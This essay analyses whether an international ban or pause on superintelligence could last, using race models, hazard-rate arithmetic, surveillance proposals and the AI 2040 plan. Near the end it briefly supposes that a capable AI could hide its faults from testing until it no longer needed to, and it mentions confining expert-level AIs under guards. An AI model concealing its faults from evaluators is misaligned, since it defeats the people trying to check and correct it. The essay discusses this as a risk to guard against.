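Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. This could be a problem if a ban collapsed, since its inspectors would have shown each country how far the others had got. More teams don't always increase the risk, though. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra competitors make it more likely that a very capable team wins without taking risks. In the model, no team can decline to race, so it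 shows how dangerous a race might be but not whether governments could prevent one.

The number of builders matters even if they all mean well, because the most optimistic one decides for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how quickly this problem worsens as the number of actors grows. In one example, the action is harmful, and each actor independently has about a 16 percent chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29 percent for two actors, 50 percent for four and 97 percent for twenty.

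Real developers don't judge independently, because they read much of the same research and hire from one another. This makes a lone optimist less likely than the formula implies, but the developers may all make the same mistake. Rivalry makes the problem worse, since a pessimist who expects an optimist to build superintelligence may decide to build it first.

Bostrom and colleagues add that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can spoil a plan. A treaty that needs every major power to sign can fail because one refuses. But sabotage could make the curse favor a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to stop a country's project if any rival considers it too dangerous, so the most worried country would decide whether any project goes ahead.

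*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their case against acting alone. This argument is reasonable for most inventions, because other people can abandon a bad one, but it is weaker when nobody can undo the damage. For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many others could have done the same but hadn't, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

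### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. Katzke and Futerman answer people who want to keep racing past that point to superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments know it, and they argue that a race would be disastrous for those reasons.

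If China expected an American project to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project that needed enormous data centers would be very hard to hide.
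- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could afford to spend time on safety.

Spies add to the difficulty. If they can steal the system, the American lead disappears. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

AI that improved fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage would also leave its makers very little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could end the democracy that advocates of the race wanted to protect.

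Katzke and Futerman conclude that the decision whether to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that imperfect inspections could be enough to keep both sides from building. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because the example assumes that building is very bad even for a country that builds alone. With Grace's payoffs and a 50 percent risk of disaster, the country would have to be 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

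The argument is strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A government that expected only a moderate lead would have less to fear from an attack, though it would also have less reason to race. The argument's weak point is its assumption that leaders understand the danger as well as the advantage. A president who believed in the advantage but thought the danger was science fiction would still race.

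Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that took the danger seriously might still race. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as one that nobody controls, building is the smaller risk. Inspections that cut the 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

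In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can be enough to start a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote a researcher who thinks Americans have promoted that story almost entirely by themselves, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment, but a company's plan isn't proof of a national race. A Chinese government that wasn't racing might start if it became convinced that the United States was.

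### Harder than the hydrogen bomb?

The hydrogen bomb is the closest precedent, because both superpowers wanted it and each feared that the other would get it first. Superintelligence would be harder to forgo for three reasons. The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted only a few years, whereas a lead in AI could grow until nobody could catch up. AI companies also earn billions of dollars from systems that bring them closer to superintelligence, while the hydrogen bomb had no commercial market. Finally, other countries could detect a hydrogen bomb test, but a training run that produced superintelligence might look like any other from outside.

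Other differences make restraint easier. In 1949 a ban on hydrogen bombs would have left the Soviet Union far behind in atomic bombs, but Chinese AI is only months behind American AI, so a ban on superintelligence would leave the two countries closer to equal. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would also protect a country that chose not to build superintelligence, much as they let the United States give up biological weapons.

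The most important difference is that a superintelligence might act against its makers, whereas a hydrogen bomb stays in storage until somebody decides to use it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project did worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials losing a race might accept a risk of more than 10 percent.

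Superintelligence is therefore uniquely hard to forgo only for governments that expect to control it. Those that expect to lose control have a reason for restraint that Truman lacked, but that reason is much weaker if they think a rival will go ahead. With Grace's numbers, a side holds back once the risk of disaster passes 45 percent if it trusts its rival, but only once the risk passes 90 percent if it expects its rival to build. A president who thought superintelligence would probably be a disaster, but was sure that China was about to build it and saw no way to prevent that, might still conclude, as Truman did, that there was no choice.

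## How long a ban could last

A president who trusted China not to build superintelligence this year would have to decide whether to trust it again next year, and every later president would face the same decision. People who think superintelligence is inevitable expect somebody to give in eventually, because even a small yearly chance of failure becomes a large one over enough years. How long a ban would last depends on its hazard rate (the probability that a ban still in force fails in a given year) and on whether that rate rises or falls as the ban ages.

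### A constant hazard rate

Suppose a ban has a constant 1 percent chance of failing in each year it is in force. The chance that it lasts n years is then 0.99^n, which is about 37 percent for a century and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 years. Its median life is about 69 years. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) showed that anything under a constant yearly risk has exactly zero chance of lasting forever.

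The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail soon. With a constant 0.01 percent chance of failure each year, a ban would also be certain to fail eventually, but its median life would be about 6,900 years.

### The number of actors

The hazard rate depends on how many actors could break the ban. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modeled a similar problem: how long a civilization would survive if several people could each destroy it. If E actors could break a ban, and each independently has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that the ban lasts y years is

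(1 − P)^(Ey)

Suppose P is 0.5 percent. With two actors, the hazard rate is about 1 percent a year and the ban's median life is about 69 years. With ten actors, the hazard rate is 4.9 percent, the median life is about 14 years, and the chance of lasting a century is below 1 percent. The number of actors may also grow. If it started at two and increased by an average of 2 percent a year, the median life would be about 43 years instead of 69.

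Sotos thought that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with nuclear weapons. For a hypothetical genetic weapon, he used a count of nearly 180,000 experienced scientists. Superintelligence is currently much closer to the nuclear case, which is Borretti's main reason for denying that it must arrive soon. He contrasts today's few frontier developers with the old idea of a lone genius who finds the right algorithm and runs it on a laptop. But he also points out that the leading companies have adopted the same succession of methods at about the same time. This suggests that a method spreads quickly once one company has it, so the number of actors able to build superintelligence may not stay small.

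### Shared inspectors and shared shocks

Sotos's formula treats the actors' decisions as independent, but governments under a ban would share inspectors and react to the same events. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt superintelligence development, has drafted a treaty under which one technical body would track chips for all members. According to MIRI's *Summary*, this body would also update the limits on computing power. Good inspectors would make it harder for every member to cheat, but if somebody learned to fool them, others could copy the method.

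Suppose ten countries would break the ban only in the same crisis, which has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. The ban's hazard rate is then 0.5 percent. It would be about 4.9 percent if each country had an independent 0.5 percent chance of breaking the ban. Shared causes can therefore make a ban safer than a formula that assumes independence implies.

But a single event can defeat every safeguard at once. Eubanks gives the example of someone who adds one independent backup of their data every year. The data then have a positive chance of lasting forever, but not if there is also a constant yearly chance of a disaster that destroys all the copies, such as a comet hitting the Earth. A war between the United States and China could similarly defeat all of a ban's safeguards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that such a war would rule out negotiations and might increase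 the pressure to build more advanced AI.

Nobody knows what the hazard rate would be, and this uncertainty raises the chance that a ban would last a long time. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent a year. The ban then has a 53 percent chance of lasting a century, compared with 37 percent if the rate were known to be the average, 1 percent. If the ban did last a century, the chance that its rate was the lower one would have risen from 50 percent to 86 percent. An old ban therefore deserves more confidence than a new one, even if nothing about it has changed.

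### A hazard rate that falls

Eventual failure does not follow if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 2 percent a year and halves every 35 years. The total hazard over all future time is

0.02 × 35 / ln 2 ≈ 1.01

and the chance that the ban never fails is e^(−1.01), or about 36 percent. The later risks shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to a finite total. This ban starts out twice as risky as one with a constant rate of 1 percent, but it has about the same chance of lasting forever as the other has of lasting a century.

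People have had the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) replies that people learn from danger, so the Cuban missile crisis, which made war more likely in 1962, made it less likely in 1963. The article also cites the bomb designer Richard Garwin's calculation that if the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time is only about 5 percent.

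The table gives the chance, in percent, that a ban lasts for various periods under different assumptions.

| Hazard rate | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 percent | 61 | 37 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ten independent actors at 0.5 percent each | 8 | 0.7 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 2 percent, halving every 35 years | 53 | 42 | 36 | 36 |
| The same, plus a constant 0.1 percent | 50 | 38 | 22 | 0 |
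| 0.5 percent, doubling every 20 years | 51 | 1 | Almost 0 | 0 |

The inevitability objection therefore depends on another premise, that the hazard rate will not fall fast enough. This is plausible if the claim is that a ban cannot last literally forever. Wars, coups and changes of government will probably always pose some risk to a ban, and even a constant 0.1 percent reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero. But a risk that small makes little difference in the first century. To show that a ban would fail within a few generations, supporters of the objection have to argue that the rate would stay high or rise.

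### What would raise the rate

The best reason to expect a rising rate is that AI of any given capability gets cheaper to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third. If both trends continued, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1.1 million five years later. Barnett reports estimates that better methods alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

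MIRI's draft treaty would cover any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips. Suppose a dangerous system now takes 100,000 of these chips to train. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after about eight years a cluster too small for the treaty to cover could train the system. At Barnett's highest rate, this would take about two years. These figures assume that research continues at its present pace, which a ban would try to prevent.

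Caps on computing power alone would probably not slow that research dramatically. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reached this conclusion after examining how much computing power past improvements in methods had needed. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months.

Some changes would also be almost impossible to reverse. Researchers cannot forget a published method, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The best open-weight models, which lag the leading models by only months, take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive.

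*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a ban on making hardware would not help for long. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised the price by 1,000 percent, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. But chips improve this fast partly because manufacturers can sell huge numbers of them, so a ban that raised prices that much would shrink the market and probably slow progress.

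### What would lower the rate

A handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett therefore thinks governments could track new chips more easily than those already sold. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that such control is unlikely to last. It reports that within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese company SMIC was supplying Huawei phones with advanced chips that the controls were meant to block. This is a serious warning about controls aimed at one large country, but China would have less reason to build its own supply under a ban that it had joined and that limited the United States equally.

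Inspectors might also get better with practice. The American and Soviet governments accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so Barnett expects a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. This advantage would disappear if AI learned to do the research itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that even perfect detection would not be enough, because the other members could not force a sufficiently powerful country to comply. Sabotage or trade sanctions might still slow such a country, but the objection is strong if the United States or China leaves the ban.

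Habit could also help a ban last. Germany's exit from nuclear power, for example, began with a moratorium that was meant to last three months. If a ban on superintelligence lasted for decades, companies would build their businesses around permitted AI, and the people who knew how to train the largest models would retire. But leaders who had never seen the danger might forget why the ban existed.

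Growing wealth might make people more cautious too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so economic growth can reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a rich world might spend more on enforcing a ban and be less willing to gamble on superintelligence. But growth also tends to bring better chips, so it could raise or lower the hazard rate.

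If a ban covered only the largest training runs, its chance of failing in any given year would probably rise, because more actors would become able to build superintelligence. That chance could fall if governments also controlled chip production and restricted research, and if they began while there were still few developers to watch. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wrote the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

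### If anyone could build it

Bostrom considers what would happen if a catastrophic technology became available to almost everyone. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The American government could close physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would also make the discovery for themselves. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, the first cities are destroyed, and governments might then confiscate glass and raid people's homes.

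Deterrence would not solve the problem, because among millions of people a few would want to destroy a city whatever happened to them. If a million people could each break a ban, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one of them would break it that year would be about 63 percent. Superintelligence might be even harder to control at that stage, because people who didn't want a disaster might still build it if they believed they could avoid one.

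Bostrom generalizes from this example in his vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and making countries cooperate. He does not claim to know that it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

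### A single world authority

The strongest protection Bostrom describes combines global government with constant surveillance. Everyone would wear a collar with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would intervene when someone acted suspiciously. He imagines the system might cost about $140 per person a year, or roughly $1.1 trillion for eight billion people.

A ban would not need far-reaching surveillance while superintelligence took a large data center to build. MIRI's draft treaty would exempt most household computers, and its executive council would initially consist of only the United States and China. But as smaller computers became sufficient to build superintelligence, surveillance would have to cover them too. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* concludes, with some uncertainty, that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly require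 a global police state.

In the past, Bostrom writes, if one country stopped developing, others continued and could eventually invade it or force it to change. A world with a single highest authority would have "no outside competitor", so no foreign power could end its restraint as American warships ended Tokugawa Japan's. New surveillance technology might also protect the authority from revolts. Such an authority is the most plausible way for the hazard rate to fall close to zero, but it could still change its mind, and nobody could stop it from repealing the ban or building superintelligence for itself.

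Using surveillance and a world government to enforce a permanent ban would risk permanent tyranny, even if the ban were meant to protect humanity's future. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Creating such a government might also require wars against countries that refused to join.

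In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention like drawing balls at random from an urn, without knowing which would be disastrous. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that people can avoid the dangerous ones. This criticism matters less for superintelligence, since people already know which technology they would be banning.

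His other, more relevant criticism is that surveillance and global policing could lead to totalitarian rule, which would make more people want to destroy civilization. In Sotos's formula, if surveillance halved the number of people able to break a ban but doubled each remaining person's chance of trying, the hazard rate would hardly change. Ćirković's main example is fictional, so it doesn't show how often oppression would make people want to destroy civilization. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the scientist Ye Wenjie invites aliens to invade the Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution.

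## What a delay would be worth

Even if a permanent ban on superintelligence is sure to fail one day, the delay could make it worth having. People who call a ban futile often overlook this. Grace suspected them of treating any force above zero as unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time", though she added that this might be unfair to them. Either way, the benefit of a ban that lasts, say, 30 years is worth estimating.

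### What the extra years could buy

The surest benefit of a delay is the extra time people get to live. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a 30-year delay lets people live for up to 30 more years, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 30 percent and about eight billion people are alive throughout. On average, the delay then adds 72 billion years of life (0.3 × 30 × 8 billion). But in the 70 percent of cases where superintelligence would have gone well, people wait 30 years for its benefits.

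A delay also gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer and governments time to prepare for it. If the 30 percent risk falls by 5 percent of its value each year, then after t years it is

30 × 0.95^t percent

The table gives the remaining risk, in percent, at this rate of progress, at a slower one and with no progress at all.

| Years of delay | No progress | Falls 2 percent a year | Falls 5 percent a year |
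|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 24.5 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 30 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 30 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

At the faster rate, the first year of delay lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points and the thirtieth by only about 0.3. A ban therefore doesn't have to last forever, or even for a century, to provide most of this benefit. If the risk never falls, people gain only the years they live during the delay.

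Nobody can know when a ban will fail, but even a fragile ban lowers the risk on average. Suppose safety improves at the faster rate and somebody builds superintelligence as soon as the ban fails. If the ban has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, the average risk at that point is about 15 percent, half the starting risk. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the average risk is about 5 percent.

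Governments might also learn during the extra years whether the ban should continue. Suppose experts can't tell whether the risk from superintelligence is 5 percent or 55 percent, and think the two equally likely. Building it now would then carry a 30 percent risk. Suppose also that research during the ban revealed the true figure but made the technology no safer. If governments lifted the ban only if the figure was 5 percent, the overall risk would be 2.5 percent for as long as the ban held in the 55 percent case.

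Grace gives less tidy reasons to expect that waiting would help. Relations between countries change often, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the covid pandemic. Even a one-year delay might therefore be long enough for people to decide they want a longer one.

### Counting future generations

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even a small cut in the risk of extinction can justify an enormous delay. Bostrom made this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), although he calculated that each second of delay in settling the galaxies around ours would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, because their stars could support so many people.

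Bostrom nonetheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is 10 million years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, and Bostrom's own estimate was over 10 million. In the example above, a 30-year delay cuts the risk by almost 24 percentage points.

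People should not necessarily wait millions of years, because other disasters could happen first. Suppose nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that chance. Waiting then helps only while it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than the risk the other dangers add. In the example, the best time to build superintelligence is after about 54 years, when the risk from it has fallen to 1.9 percent. If the other dangers were a tenth as large, the best time would be after about 98 years.

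The impersonal view also gives little support to a ban that really lasts forever. If people could never settle other stars without superintelligence, giving it up for good would waste almost as much as extinction. Someone with this view could still campaign for a permanent ban, but they would have to hope that, once the danger had passed, the ban failed or a later generation repealed it.

### Counting only people alive now

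A person-affecting view leads to much more impatience. It counts only what happens to particular people, in this case those alive now, and gives no weight to creating future ones. Bostrom worked out what this view implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), without claiming that it is the whole of morality. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes completely.

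His simplest rule compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

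This is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's lives by only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Governments could also build superintelligence later, so in Bostrom's next model the risk falls over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In the example with a 30 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year, launching immediately is best by his formula. The first year of waiting would cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points, but about 1.75 percent of people would lose their chance of a very long life. This is because 2.5 percent of people die each year in the model, and 70 percent of them would have survived an immediate launch. By the same formula, a 30-year wait would make the launch much safer but reduce average remaining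 life expectancy from 980 years to about 640.

In Bostrom's model, the optimal delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting gains little. Most of the optimal delays are shorter than ten years, except when the initial risk is very high.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the risk of dying soon matters more. In the example, the best launch date is then about five years away, when launching would carry a risk of about 23 percent. The effect can reverse if superintelligence would make life far better as well as longer, because impatient people would want that better life sooner.

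Bostrom also allows for people who value their tenth century of life less than their first. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Taking this into account makes the recommended waits somewhat longer.

In the example, the advice to launch immediately rests on a questionable simplification. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, but his model uses more than three times that rate from the first year. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today are fairly young, so they will die later than in the model. At the actual rate, only about 0.5 percent of people would lose their chance of a very long life during a year's wait, while the cut in risk would save 1.5 percent. Waiting is then clearly better at first. The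 death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay in the example would probably still be more than a decade, even without discounting.

Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon drop by 90 percent without superintelligence. Grace thinks AI systems built for medicine could help achieve this, so a ban that permitted them might do less harm. Bostrom doubts that such systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

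### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, a leading thinker on extinction risk, had published such an argument. In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people now alive care about them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who already exist. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because the young worry about their parents as the old worry about their grandchildren.

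Häggström also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a total prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

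Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of disaster can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simplest rule therefore treats two deals as equally good: a 97 percent chance that everybody dies, and certain death for 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. A critic in an online discussion of the paper argued that almost everyone would find the second deal horrible. The first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have children.

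Bostrom replied in the same discussion that his rule is only a test of whether superintelligence would raise average life expectancy, and that he never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Both points are fair, but a milder form of the objection applies to his more realistic models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal launch date in the version without discounting is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. A calculation of average life expectancy can't show that anyone has the right to impose that risk on people who would refuse it.

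The calculation is still useful to someone considering a ban, because it shows that delay has victims. Many people whom a safe superintelligence might have saved would die during a 30-year ban. Supporters of such a ban need to believe that the delay would make superintelligence much safer, that future generations matter a good deal, or that people are entitled to refuse the risk.

### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

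The most detailed proposal for a delay is *AI 2040*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but an agreement between the United States and China postpones it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the authors think people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They therefore accept the inevitability objection's conclusion and still think a delay is worth a huge effort.

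*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the plan would work. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, though he is not listed as an author. The two governments would take joint control of new AI chips, trace about 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centers that the other country's inspectors could monitor. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, pausing in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems would spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe, while guards and other AIs kept them confined to secure data centers.

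Alexander gives four reasons not to wait much longer:

- Agreements collapse. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.
- A country could use the missing 1.5 percent of chips to build a dangerous system in secret, which the authors think would take somewhat more than a decade.
- Better chips and methods would eventually let small laboratories build dangerous AI.
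- The longer the delay, the longer the world faces dangers that AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his coauthors are not very confident in their own plan. They put the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). Even if governments do adopt it, he thinks there is about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project put the chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. Over ten years, that works out to about a 6.7 percent chance each year. At that rate, a ban would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years.

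The project also describes a "Plan S", in which governments shut down advanced AI development. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, supporters of this approach hoped to gain more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that might be better than its own. It prefers Plan A mainly because it thinks a shutdown would probably break down eventually. But it expects the Plan A agreement to be about as likely to fail as to last ten years, so the better plan may be the one that leaves the world less exposed when it fails.

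### The computing overhang

A delay could do harm if computing power piled up while developers were barred from using it to build stronger AI. When the ban ended, they could use all of it at once. Researchers call this stockpile a computing overhang. Bostrom includes it in a long list of ways a pause could backfire, since it might make progress more explosive than if AI had advanced steadily.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how serious this could be for *AI 2040*, which slows the improvement of AI methods but lets countries keep building data centers. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the burst would be 25 times as fast as without the plan, and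 a year's progress could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would be about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress could take less than a day.

The overhang would also make the agreement less stable. A country that could secretly build superintelligence within a week would be more tempted to try, and others might try first out of fear. *AI 2040* proposes to deter such attempts by making each side able to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. But Forethought doubts that China would destroy the American data centers if the United States broke the agreement, because China would lose its own in return and might still lose the race.

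This danger comes from letting chips accumulate rather than from delay itself. Forethought leans toward limiting the construction of data centers and chip factories first, and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. This approach has drawbacks, because methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and Forethought thinks systems that improve through added computing power are probably easier to monitor. But governments could relax limits on hardware later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy data centers that companies had already built.

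In the worked example, 30 years of safety progress cuts the risk from 30 percent to 6.4 percent, so the overhang released by a sudden collapse of the ban would have to make superintelligence almost five times as dangerous to cancel the benefit of waiting. After ten years the risk is 18 percent, and an increase of about 1.7 times would be enough. A ban that allowed chips to pile up and then failed early could therefore leave people worse off than no ban. Forethought adds that the overhang matters little to people who already think disaster is almost certain, and most to those who expect AI to progress gradually and fairly safely by default.

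### Careless developers and missing models

Another worry is that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. A worldwide ban with inspections would bind careless developers too, but some might still work in secret. The AI Futures Project estimated a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach the level of the best human experts undetected before 2040. Bostrom also warns that a ban might exempt national security work. AI work would then move to the armed forces, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill at making AI safe.

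Going faster isn't always the best response, even when a careless rival continues. Grace built a model in which two sides divide their effort between speed and safety, and each side's safety work helps the other half as much as it helps itself. In one case she tried, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and an AI built without enough safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The other side should then put all its effort into safety, even though doing so guarantees that it loses the race, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the chance of winning. Grace thinks the model is probably not very good, but it shows that the best response depends on details that people who favor racing rarely check.

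Delay would also achieve less if safety researchers needed advanced models to study. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a nearly ready system, because they can test it and use it to help with the research. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. If he is right, safety research would progress slowly in the early years of a ban that began today, and the 5 percent a year in the example might be too optimistic.

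But a late pause is hard to arrange. Developers would have to stop when the reward seemed closest, and they might not recognize the last safe moment. Testing might not reveal a system's faults, because a system clever enough to understand its situation could hide them until it no longer needed to. A company that paused alone would have only a few months before its rivals caught up, which Kokotajlo thinks is far too short. He isn't sure that even ten years would be enough, and expects success in that time only with a lot of help from trustworthy AI.

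If a ban began now, researchers could still study existing models, which already misbehave in ways that nobody fully understands. *AI 2040* would also allow AI up to the level of the best human experts, in the hope of gaining most of the safety windfall without building superintelligence. The more capable AI would speed up safety research, but the agreement would be more fragile, because developers would be much closer to superintelligence if it broke down.

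### Permanent ban or pause?

Campaigners who want the longest delay have to choose between a permanent ban and a pause. A ten-year pause ends unless its supporters win a political fight to renew it, while a permanent ban stays in force until its opponents get it repealed. Developers and chipmakers who expect a pause to end in ten years also have reason to keep their research teams together and stockpile chips for the restart, which adds to the overhang. If they believe a ban is permanent, they will invest in something else.

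But demanding a permanent ban loses supporters, as the far larger following of the conditional *Statement on Superintelligence* suggests. Someone who fears superintelligence and also hopes it will cure diseases can support a pause but would have to oppose a permanent ban. Bostrom, for example, lists a pause turning into a permanent ban as one of the dangers of pausing.

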